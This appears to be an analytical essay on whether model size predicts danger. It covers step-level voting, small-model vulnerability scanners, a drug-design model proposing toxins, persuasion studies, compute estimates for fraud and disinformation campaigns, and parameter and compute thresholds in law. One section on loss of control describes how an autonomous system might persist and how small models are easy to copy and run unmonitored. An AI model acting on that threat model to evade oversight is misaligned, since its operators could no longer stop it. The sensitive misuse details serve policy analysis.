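Checking each step makes long tasks more likely to succeed. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and has the model try again whenever it finds a mistake. Then only about one step in 1,000 goes wrong undetected, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Replacing the model with one that makes a tenth as many errors would have about the same effect.

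Software can also check a step without a separate checker, by having the model do the step several times and counting votes. Meyerson and colleagues keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.99, the formula gives these results:

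| Lead required (k) | Average calls per step | Chance of error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | about 1 in 9,800 | 99.0% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | about 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | about 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

About four calls per step are enough to make an otherwise hopeless million-step task succeed almost every time. The lead one answer needs over the others grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly more calls per step.

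Voting helps only when the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a step and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of getting that step right from 40% to 23%. The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. If a model misreads a situation the same way every time, the vote will pick the wrong answer however many samples are taken, and one such step can make a million-step task fail even if every other step is right.

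### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER on this principle and ran it on the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi. Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new arrangement. The software required a lead of three votes. It also discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such responses were often a sign that the model was confused. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones.

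The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. The researchers describe it as relatively small, but OpenAI has not published its parameter count. In their tests of single steps, small models without special training in reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. They estimated that gpt-oss-20b would have been the cheapest choice, and chose gpt-4.1-mini only because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the open model.

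Dividing the task was essential to the result. The chance that several calls agree on a whole sequence of moves shrinks rapidly as the sequence gets longer, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Short calls also keep the prompt short, so the model never has to read through a long history.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. People supplied the strategy, the steps were all of the same kind, and a few lines of text gave the model all the information it needed. In the paper's terms, the experiment tested execution rather than insight. Preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, in which models divided up the problem themselves, gave promising results, but nobody has shown that the method works for open-ended tasks such as planning an investigation. MAKER shows that a long task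 does not always require a model that is reliable over long stretches, but it doesn't show that a small model can work out the strategy itself.

Meyerson and colleagues think their approach would be safer than building ever larger models, because each call receives only a small part of the task and people can inspect each call. That safety comes from how the work is divided and audited, so someone who splits a harmful task into small steps and skips the audit still gets the reliability.

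### Calling a larger model

If a small model can send questions to a larger one, the size of the local file is almost no guide to what the system can do. Su and colleagues at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong used a method called ToolOrchestra to train Qwen3-8B to decide at each turn whether to search, run code or call another model. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, low cost and following the user's preferences. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, could call models including GPT-5 and several specialized in mathematics or programming.

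| System | HLE | FRAMES | Average cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 3.2% | 24.2% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with search and code | 4.7% | 26.5% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with search, code and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B with the same tools and models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 with search and code | 35.1% | 74.0% | 30.2 |

Before any new training, access to other models raised Qwen3-8B's HLE score from 4.7% to 30.6%. Most of that competence came from GPT-5, which Qwen3-8B called heavily. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds, so a model with 8 billion parameters can learn to coordinate other models well. The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, beat GPT-5 by only about two points. Its score fell to 22.0% when the researchers replaced the available models with a set that did not include GPT-5. This was still higher than the other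 systems they tested with that set, but the drop confirms that the score depends heavily on which models are available.

When a small model calls a larger one run by a company, the company can log requests, refuse them or close the account. This protection doesn't depend on the small model's size, and it disappears if the larger model is an open-weight one on a rented machine. Anyone who certifies the small model has to specify what it may connect to and show that others can't change this.

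### Many copies at once

Small models also need little compute, so a user can run many copies. If one attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. This helps only if someone can recognize the successful attempt and the attempts fail for different reasons. More attempts do not help if the model cannot do the task at all.

A lower price can make up for a low success rate. *Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, notes that running an open model ten times still makes financial sense if each run costs a tenth as much. Searching software for flaws suits this approach because a program can be divided into thousands of files that different copies of a model examine at the same time. In 2026, this kind of search became the subject of a public dispute about how much of an AI system's ability comes from the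 model.

### The dispute over finding software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to it, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's examples included a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that the advantage in AI cybersecurity lies in the system around the model. Fort founded AISLE, a company that builds such systems, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

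Fort gave eight models a single prompt containing the flawed part of the FreeBSD code and an explanation of its role. All eight recognized the flaw, including the small model gpt-oss-20b and the large model DeepSeek R1. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler, and Fort graded the models' answers to it from A+ to F. gpt-oss-120b got the top grade, while Qwen3 32B, which had recognized the FreeBSD flaw, failed and said the code was sound.

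Models that call every piece of code flawed would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader pointed this out, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b correctly found nothing wrong every time. The smaller gpt-oss-20b reported a flaw in the repaired code all three times. Fort acknowledged that his prompt had probably encouraged the models to report a flaw. He also said the experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. The models discussed how an attack might work, but nobody had them build and test one.

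Semgrep tested models under conditions closer to Anthropic's original search. It gave each model a whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times. No model correctly identified either flaw this way, and most attempts failed even when the testers pointed to the right function. This suggests that Fort's results depended largely on the selection of the code. But the test did not include the small gpt-oss models, and the models that failed included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were among the strongest publicly available models at the time. The test is therefore better evidence of a gap between Mythos and other models than of a difference between small and large ones.

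The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a separate replication in which Vidoc Security ran the same two large models in an open-source coding agent. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three. Opus 4.6 had failed under Semgrep's setup, so failure in one setup is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection that he had chosen the code by hand. He built a scanner of about 1,700 lines that checks every file in a codebase separately. One call to a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does, and another, whose prompt includes examples of common flaws, looks for flaws in it. Further calls question each finding over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence. A last call decides whether to keep the finding. The scanner has no planning agent and doesn't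 run any code.

Fort first tested the models on the one file that contained the known FreeBSD flaw. Over three runs, gpt-oss-20b found it twice and gpt-oss-120b found it every time. On the repaired file, gpt-oss-20b reported nothing related to the flaw in all three runs, whereas in the earlier study it had raised a false alarm every time. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, but the inputs and prompts differed, so the comparison is imperfect. It still suggests that repeated questioning gave the model better judgment than it showed in a single answer.

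Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano. The scan took ten hours. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the comparison tests together cost less than $100. Hundreds of candidates passed the automatic questioning, but many were wrong. He ranked them by confidence and had the top 30 to 40 reviewed more closely, with the help of AI coding assistants. Several were real errors, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another, about 26 years old, when Fort wrote.

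The reply largely answers the objection, because nobody told the system where to look. But the test replayed the known flaw on a single file, so it does not show whether the flaw would have ranked near the top of hundreds of candidates in a full scan. Fort did not claim to have found the subtler OpenBSD flaw this way, and he expected the scanner to miss many of AISLE's own more complex discoveries.

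For the simpler flaw, most of what a small model needed to produce a useful result came from the scaffolding. The model recognized a familiar kind of mistake when looking at the right code. The scaffolding divided the code, supplied expert knowledge in the prompts, questioned the model repeatedly, and included a final review by people and probably stronger models. The model made more of a difference for the subtler flaw. Neither study measured how much scaffolding can help a small model build a working attack.

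A later benchmark supports the same conclusion. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers one class of flaw, and an open-weight model found more of these flaws than Mythos and raised fewer false alarms. Semgrep also reported a large gap between models used alone and models inside custom software. But Semgrep made one of the custom systems itself, graded Mythos by a different method, and ran Mythos in a configuration meant to look for many kinds of flaw.

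### What remains limited

Context length still constrains small systems. MAKER worked because each step needed only a few lines of information. Taking over a large software project requires keeping track of decisions made in many places. To do this, a model needs either a long prompt, which makes its output less reliable, or a summary, which may omit an important detail. Fort's scanner had the same problem on a smaller scale. It skipped files too large for a small model's context window and examined the others one at a time, with only text searches to connect them. This makes it harder to find flaws that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code.

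Recovering from mistakes is also difficult. When Snell and colleagues let their model revise its answers in sequence, it changed about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The model had trained only on sequences whose earlier answers were wrong, so it had learned to change answers even when they were right. The researchers solved this by keeping all the answers and using a checker or a majority vote to choose among them. MAKER likewise discarded confused responses instead of trying to repair them. Starting again is easy in mathematics or a puzzle, but an agent cannot undo deleting a file or alerting a network's defenders.

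Long tasks without a reliable checker remain the hardest case. Each success described here relied on some way of telling good work from bad, whether a trained checker, a vote among answers that were usually right, or a person reading the best 40 candidates. Many computing tasks are easy to check, because a program either runs or fails and a password either works or doesn't. But an early mistake in a laboratory procedure may take weeks to show, and it may never be clear whether a business plan was good. How far scaffolding can extend a small model therefore depends on the task as much as on the model, and a developer who measures only parameter count learns nothing about which checks are available or what software might use them.

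## Dangerous abilities that do not require a general or large model

A small model with good scaffolding may still be a specialist. Its developer could argue that it does one job very well but is safe because it can do nothing else. This argument relies on the fourth premise, that a system without general competence is not dangerous. Whether that is true depends on the kind of danger.

People can misuse a narrow ability, for instance by having a chemistry model propose poisons. They can also do harm through volume, as in mass fraud, where a computer produces hundreds of thousands of individually unremarkable outputs. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an autonomous system keeps acting in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop.

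### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses software called MegaSyn to propose new drug molecules. In a 2022 paper, its researcher Fabio Urbina and several colleagues described using it to propose toxic molecules instead. It produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new molecules that might be toxic. King's College London, where one of the co-authors works, called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs (*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

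MegaSyn designs molecules and has no general competence. It is also small compared with language models. Molecule generators of this type usually have millions of parameters, not billions, and the 2015 computer that ran MegaSyn could not have run a very large model at a useful speed.

Biological models vary widely in size. ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given protein shape, has about 1.7 million parameters. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, has about 93 million. ESM3, which generates proteins, has an open version with 1.4 billion parameters and a largest version with 98 billion, and the DNA model Evo 2 comes in sizes of 7 and 40 billion. Laboratories around the world use ProteinMPNN for serious design work, although ESM3's largest version has more than 50,000 times as many parameters. Evo 2's developers tried to limit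 its dangerous uses by restricting its training data, not its size, and left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

Not everyone found the MegaSyn result alarming. In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. Urbina and his colleagues described their results as "virtual potential toxic molecules", and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. To turn a predicted molecule into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance, survive handling it and deliver it to victims, and the software doesn't help with any of those steps.

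This objection makes MegaSyn a weaker example, but it does not show that a small model must have limited abilities. MegaSyn is not dangerous by itself, because a person must do everything that comes after the design. But the same is true of any tool, including a large general model that only answers questions. A more useful test is whether the model gives its users something they lacked. A trained chemist with ill intent already knows of dangerous compounds, so MegaSyn adds little unless a new one would escape existing controls. An untrained person would not know what to do with its output. But it might help someone with some training, even though it is small and narrow.

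Fort's code scanner is a clearer case of a narrow ability being enough, because less work remains once its small model recognizes a software flaw.

### Persuasion in a single message

Political persuasion is easier to measure than toxicity, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after they read a message. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in April and May 2024 with 25,982 American adults. Most received one message of 150 to 250 words on a policy issue, while a control group saw no message.

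People wrote a few of the messages, and 24 language models generated the rest. Two of the models were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest available. The other 22 were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned all 22 on the same general instructions so that differences in later training would not distort the comparison.

A message from a model of average size in the sample, 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers 5.8 points toward its position on a 100-point scale. Each tenfold increase in active parameters added about 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3). On this estimate, growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much persuasiveness as growing from 100 billion to a trillion. A curve that flattens sooner fitted the data better. Extending that curve gives an estimate that a model with 3 trillion parameters would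 move readers less than one point further than a model with 300 billion.

Open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters wrote messages about as persuasive as those written by Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and people. A model of that size runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

Size did matter among the smallest models. The smallest, Pythia-70M, often wrote incoherent or off-topic text. Hackenburg and colleagues scored every message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less did not persuade anyone, and the largest models scored a perfect 3. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no reliable effect of size. Larger models may therefore have been more persuasive mainly because they did what the prompt asked, although the researchers caution that their experiment was not designed to prove this.

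The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) suggests that a model can write a single persuasive message once it has enough parameters to produce coherent text on a given subject, and that extra parameters help little. Getting a model to that point also takes little fine-tuning. In a pilot experiment, 10,000 general-purpose training examples made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as persuasive as Meta's own tuned version.

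### Persuasion in conversation

Model size might matter more in a conversation than in a single written message, because a conversation gives the model more chances to use its knowledge. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, had half a billion parameters. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

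This time the researchers measured scale by training compute, since developers had not published the sizes of several models. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

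The researchers also tried to make a small model more persuasive. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

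In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg concluded that "very small, widely-available models" can match the persuasiveness of massive proprietary ones. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a second model chose the replies, and it was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations with real people. The system's persuasiveness therefore came partly from a large proprietary model. A small model might choose replies nearly as well, since picking a good reply is often easier than writing one, but the researchers did not test this.

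The study also gives a reason larger models might keep some advantage. Each additional factual claim a model made went with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and larger models store more facts, although a small one can look facts up. The claims don't all have to be true to persuade people. More than 30% of those made by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model were inaccurate, but GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had a similar rate in one of the experiments.

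An experiment with 18,978 conversations points to the same mechanism. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that leading AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only if it was limited to writing at human speed and length. The AI's advantage seems to come largely from producing a lot of relevant information quickly. Small models are fast too, but the result concerns leading systems, and a small model might run out of good arguments sooner.

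A shift of a few points in surveyed opinion is not a severe harm, and few people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. Persuasion becomes a serious danger mainly when someone can repeat it across a large population, so cost matters.

### Fraud and disinformation on a home computer

Besides tracking how fast models shrink, Puri estimated how much computing power a criminal would need. He started from real cases so that the scale of each campaign would be realistic:

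| Type of campaign | Case it was based on | What the AI would have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a network company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Disinformation | Automated accounts active around the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |
| Fake nude images | The DeepNude app, released in 2019 | About 100,000 images in one to three months |
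| Voice-cloning fraud | Telephone scams reported in 2023 | Live replies within one or two seconds |

He measured the arithmetic and memory traffic that small open models needed for each piece of text, image or speech on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017. He then simulated each campaign many times while varying details such as the length of an email or the size of the language model, from 2 to 30 billion parameters. To allow for factors he had not modeled, he widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions.

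For every campaign, most of the estimated range fell within what one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, can do. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimates, and Puri notes that someone could buy ten secondhand for thousands of dollars.

A disinformation campaign of 65,000 posts over two weeks needs little computing power. At 100 tokens per post, it requires 6.5 million tokens, or about 5.4 per second. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each occupies 14 GB, and a computer has to read all of it for every token, so the campaign requires reading about 75 GB per second. Apple's M2 Ultra chip can read about 800 GB per second, so it could generate the posts for ten such campaigns at once.

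Some of these campaigns don't need a language model. DeepNude was built on a lightweight image model that could only alter pictures. Puri cites an experiment in which an image generator with fewer than a billion parameters made faces that people correctly identified as generated about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People detected synthetic speech at a similar rate in another experiment, whose dataset included a speech generator with fewer than 10 million parameters. Such models can be used to humiliate or defraud people even though they have no general competence.

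Puri's simulation estimates the cost of running a campaign but doesn't test whether it would succeed. He acknowledges that it is "not totally proven" that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns, though he expects that they soon will if they can't already. This caveat matters most for email fraud. His simulation assumes that the criminal has already broken into the company's email accounts and that the model only has to write convincing messages. His evidence that AI can write such messages comes from Claude 3.5, a proprietary model. He reasons that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking based on users' preferences, but that ranking doesn't test whether a model's emails would persuade employees to wire money.

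Criminals and propagandists have operated without modern AI. People wrote the emails that deceived Ubiquiti in 2015, and the accounts posting about Brexit needed only simple automation. Writing text was rarely the main obstacle. A propagandist also needs accounts that a social network won't remove and readers who pay attention, and a fraudster needs a way to collect the money. A small model reduces labor costs, which probably increases the number of attempts more than the damage each one does.

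Causing harm through volume thus has little to do with generality. The output only has to be good enough, and once a small model reaches that quality, its size is an advantage because the same chip can produce more output than it could with a larger model.

### Losing control of an autonomous system

People have lost control of software that had no learned parameters. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It did so much more often than he had intended and disrupted an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. In August 2012 faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes before the staff stopped it. Both programs were narrow and tiny, but they had access to many computers or to a stock exchange, and they acted faster than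 people could respond.

Both episodes ended quickly because neither program could adapt. Administrators closed the security holes that Morris's program used, and it had no way to find others. To stay out of control for months, a system would have to keep finding computers to run on and get around whatever people did to stop it. No developer could foresee every obstacle, so the system would have to handle problems it had not been prepared for, which is close to the definition of general competence. The fourth premise is most convincing here, because a lasting loss of control probably requires generality, even though narrow systems can cause brief ones.

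It is less clear whether this also requires a large model. Nobody has proved a useful minimum size for general competence, and scaffolding can make a small model more reliable. Small models are also easier to copy and run. At 12.8 GiB, gpt-oss-20b would take about 18 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection and could then run on a good laptop. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 22 hours and need a server with several specialized chips, which are easier to monitor than laptops.

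But the practical evidence suggests that larger models would be better at staying out of control for months, because that takes thousands of steps and small differences in reliability add up. Most published tests of long autonomous work have used leading models, so as of 2026 there is little direct evidence about small ones. The nearest comparison is AISI's July test of hacking ability, where the open model GLM-5.2 fell further behind when attacking a whole simulated network than on separate tasks. GLM-5.2 is not small, so the test shows only that a gap that looks modest on short tasks can be wider on long ones. If small models fall behind in the same way, size would predict the ability to stay out of control better than it predicts the ability to commit fraud or persuade people.

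### Knowledge that could help build weapons

The best evidence for a link between size and danger comes from tests of hazardous knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions themselves are harmless, but they test knowledge related to what could help someone cause harm. Each has four answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

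| Model | Parameters | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 57% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 66% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 82% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 85% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 75% | 50% | 53% |
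| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 81% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 84% | 64% | 63% |

Within each model family, scores rose with size in all three subjects. In biology, the Llama score rose 16 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters but only 12 more between 8 and 405 billion. In chemistry, it rose 13 points and then 20 over the same ranges, so the largest models still had a clear advantage.

Size looks less reliable when different model families are compared. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters slightly outscored Llama 3.1 with 405 billion on cybersecurity, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion did about as well as Llama with 3 billion in biology. A size limit that excluded only the 405-billion-parameter model would have allowed a model that did at least as well on cybersecurity.

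Dombrowski and colleagues note that they studied only two families and that the questions are an indirect measure. Multiple-choice questions mostly test whether a model recognizes the right answer. They do not measure whether it could help with the practical problems a person would face over weeks of trying to build a weapon. The results fit the counting argument, since many of the questions depend on stored facts. For the same reason, a search tool or a specialist training set could close much of the gap, but the study did not test this because both families consisted of general models answering without tools.

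These scores may understate how much breadth matters to a novice. Someone without training may not know which question to ask, or may fail to notice a mistake in the answer. A general assistant, unlike a narrow design model, can explain the background, notice a misunderstanding and move between subjects as problems come up. Size is therefore a more plausible guide to how much a model could help a novice than to how much it could help an expert, who may need only one good design.

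### Where a parameter count is informative

Comparing models by size is most reliable within one family that a developer trained in the same way. The larger model will probably know more about hazardous subjects and go longer without a serious mistake. Size is a weaker guide when the models come from different developers or years, because differences in training can outweigh a several-fold difference in size.

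Parameter count helps predict how persuasive a model is mainly at small sizes. There is good reason to doubt that a model with 70 million parameters can write convincing propaganda, but the difference between 7 billion and 700 billion parameters matters much less. People committing mass fraud care about cost as much as quality, so a smaller, cheaper model may cause more harm than a larger one that writes slightly better emails.

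Some of the worst dangers, such as an autonomous system that nobody can stop or a novice getting expert help with a weapon, seem to depend most on model size. Small models are better suited to fraud and propaganda than to these, and such crimes usually do less damage in each case but happen far more often. Biological and chemical design is an exception, because the worst outcome is severe but some of the useful models have only a few million parameters. The obstacles to misuse there are mostly laboratory skill, materials and equipment.

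## Size thresholds in laws and proposed agreements

Size predicts capability best among models from one family, but a regulator has to write one rule for every developer. The rule has to cover future models, and developers need to know in advance whether it applies to them. A numerical threshold is easier for them to check than a description of danger. But a size threshold separates safe models from dangerous ones only while dangerous abilities require a model above the threshold.

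### Parameter counts in legal texts

The European Union's AI Act refers to parameter counts in two places. One is Recital 98, which concerns general-purpose AI models, those that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the recital, a model shows significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties of their own.

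The recital treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, without implying that smaller models are narrow. The figure is a rough guide, since the open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters and works only with proteins.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria that the European Commission considers when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. One criterion is the number of parameters. Others include the training data, training compute, benchmark results and number of users. The annex sets no parameter threshold, so a low count might help a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it could not settle the question.

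Of these legal texts, US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to adopting the argument that a small model cannot be dangerous. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had, among other properties, "at least tens of billions of parameters" and high performance, or the potential for it, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. A model had to meet every condition, so one with 8 billion parameters fell outside the definition even if it could help someone design a weapon. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

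None of the three provisions specifies whether to count total or active parameters, and none mentions numerical precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion total parameters and 5 billion active ones, so it could fall on either side of a 10-billion-parameter threshold, depending on which count a court accepted.

### Why most rules count training compute

Most of the obligations in these laws depend on training compute rather than parameter count. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission replaced the billion-parameter threshold with an indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. A model above that figure counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video, so a protein model like ESM3 does not. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic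 risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

American rules set higher thresholds. Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses the 10^26 threshold and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

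In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defense of basing thresholds on training compute. They argue that training compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that a cloud company can check it without seeing the model or its data. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing and 10^26 about $70 million.

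A parameter count has some of these advantages, but it doesn't reflect how long the developer trained the model. A developer facing a parameter limit can recover much of the lost ability by training a smaller model on more data, but a compute limit includes that extra training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so each compute threshold can be converted to a model size once the amount of data is known. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) and *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre) each propose an international limit that can be placed on the same scale.

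| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | Size if trained on 15 trillion tokens | Size if trained on 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 0.1 billion | 9 billion |
| 10^23 | EU: general-purpose model | 1.1 billion | 29 billion |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues: ban | 11 billion | 91 billion |
| 10^25 | EU: presumed systemic risk; Aguirre: reporting | 110 billion | 290 billion |
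| 10^26 | California and New York | 1.1 trillion | 910 billion |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: ban | 11 trillion | 2.9 trillion |

A compute threshold limits model size only loosely. At 10^23 FLOP, the largest permitted model could have 1 billion parameters if it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, or 29 billion if it were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts nearly every model that anyone would call small.

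### Which computation counts

The rules differ on how much of the computation behind a distilled model they count. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used for everything intended to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This wording covers the computation a teacher model uses to write examples, but it doesn't clearly cover the teacher's own training.

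California's law counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an existing model. Its definition doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it closer to California's law, so the June text shows one way to draft such a rule but may not be the current law.

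The proposal in an appendix to the full essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) counts the most computation. It includes every computation that could have affected a model, including those that prepared its data. A distilled model's total therefore includes the training of the larger model it learned from. Discarded runs don't count.

The training compute attributed to the 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1 depends on which training is counted. Under the earlier assumptions, writing the examples and training the student on them took about 5 × 10^20 operations. Alibaba trained the underlying Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Under the European wording, the total is still about 1.8 × 10^24, because the distillation adds so little. Aguirre's method also adds R1's 4 × 10^24, which brings the total to nearly 6 × 10^24. Both totals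 are below 10^25, where the EU's presumption and Aguirre's reporting duty begin.

New York's distillation clause would not have covered the distilled model either, because R1 itself took too little compute to be a frontier model under the bill. The cost condition would also have excluded it, since at Heim and Koessler's prices the distillation cost about $350, or about $1.3 million including the base model.

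Heim and Koessler would not count compute used after the main training run. They consider it impractical to measure again each time a downstream developer fine-tunes a model, and they say fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A rule that excludes this later compute may therefore miss changes that matter far more than their small share of compute suggests.

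That share has since grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that industry observers put it at 10 to 20% for models trained to reason. They list further questions that a precise rule would have to answer, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether a model inherits the compute of another model that discovered a better design for it. They think all of these questions can be answered, but expect states to answer them differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

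### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous ability needs a model with 100 billion parameters today, and a law exempts every model with fewer than 10 billion. The exemption is sound until the required size falls tenfold. If S is the size needed now, E is the exemption limit and h is the time in which the required size halves, the exemption lasts for

t = h × log2(S/E).

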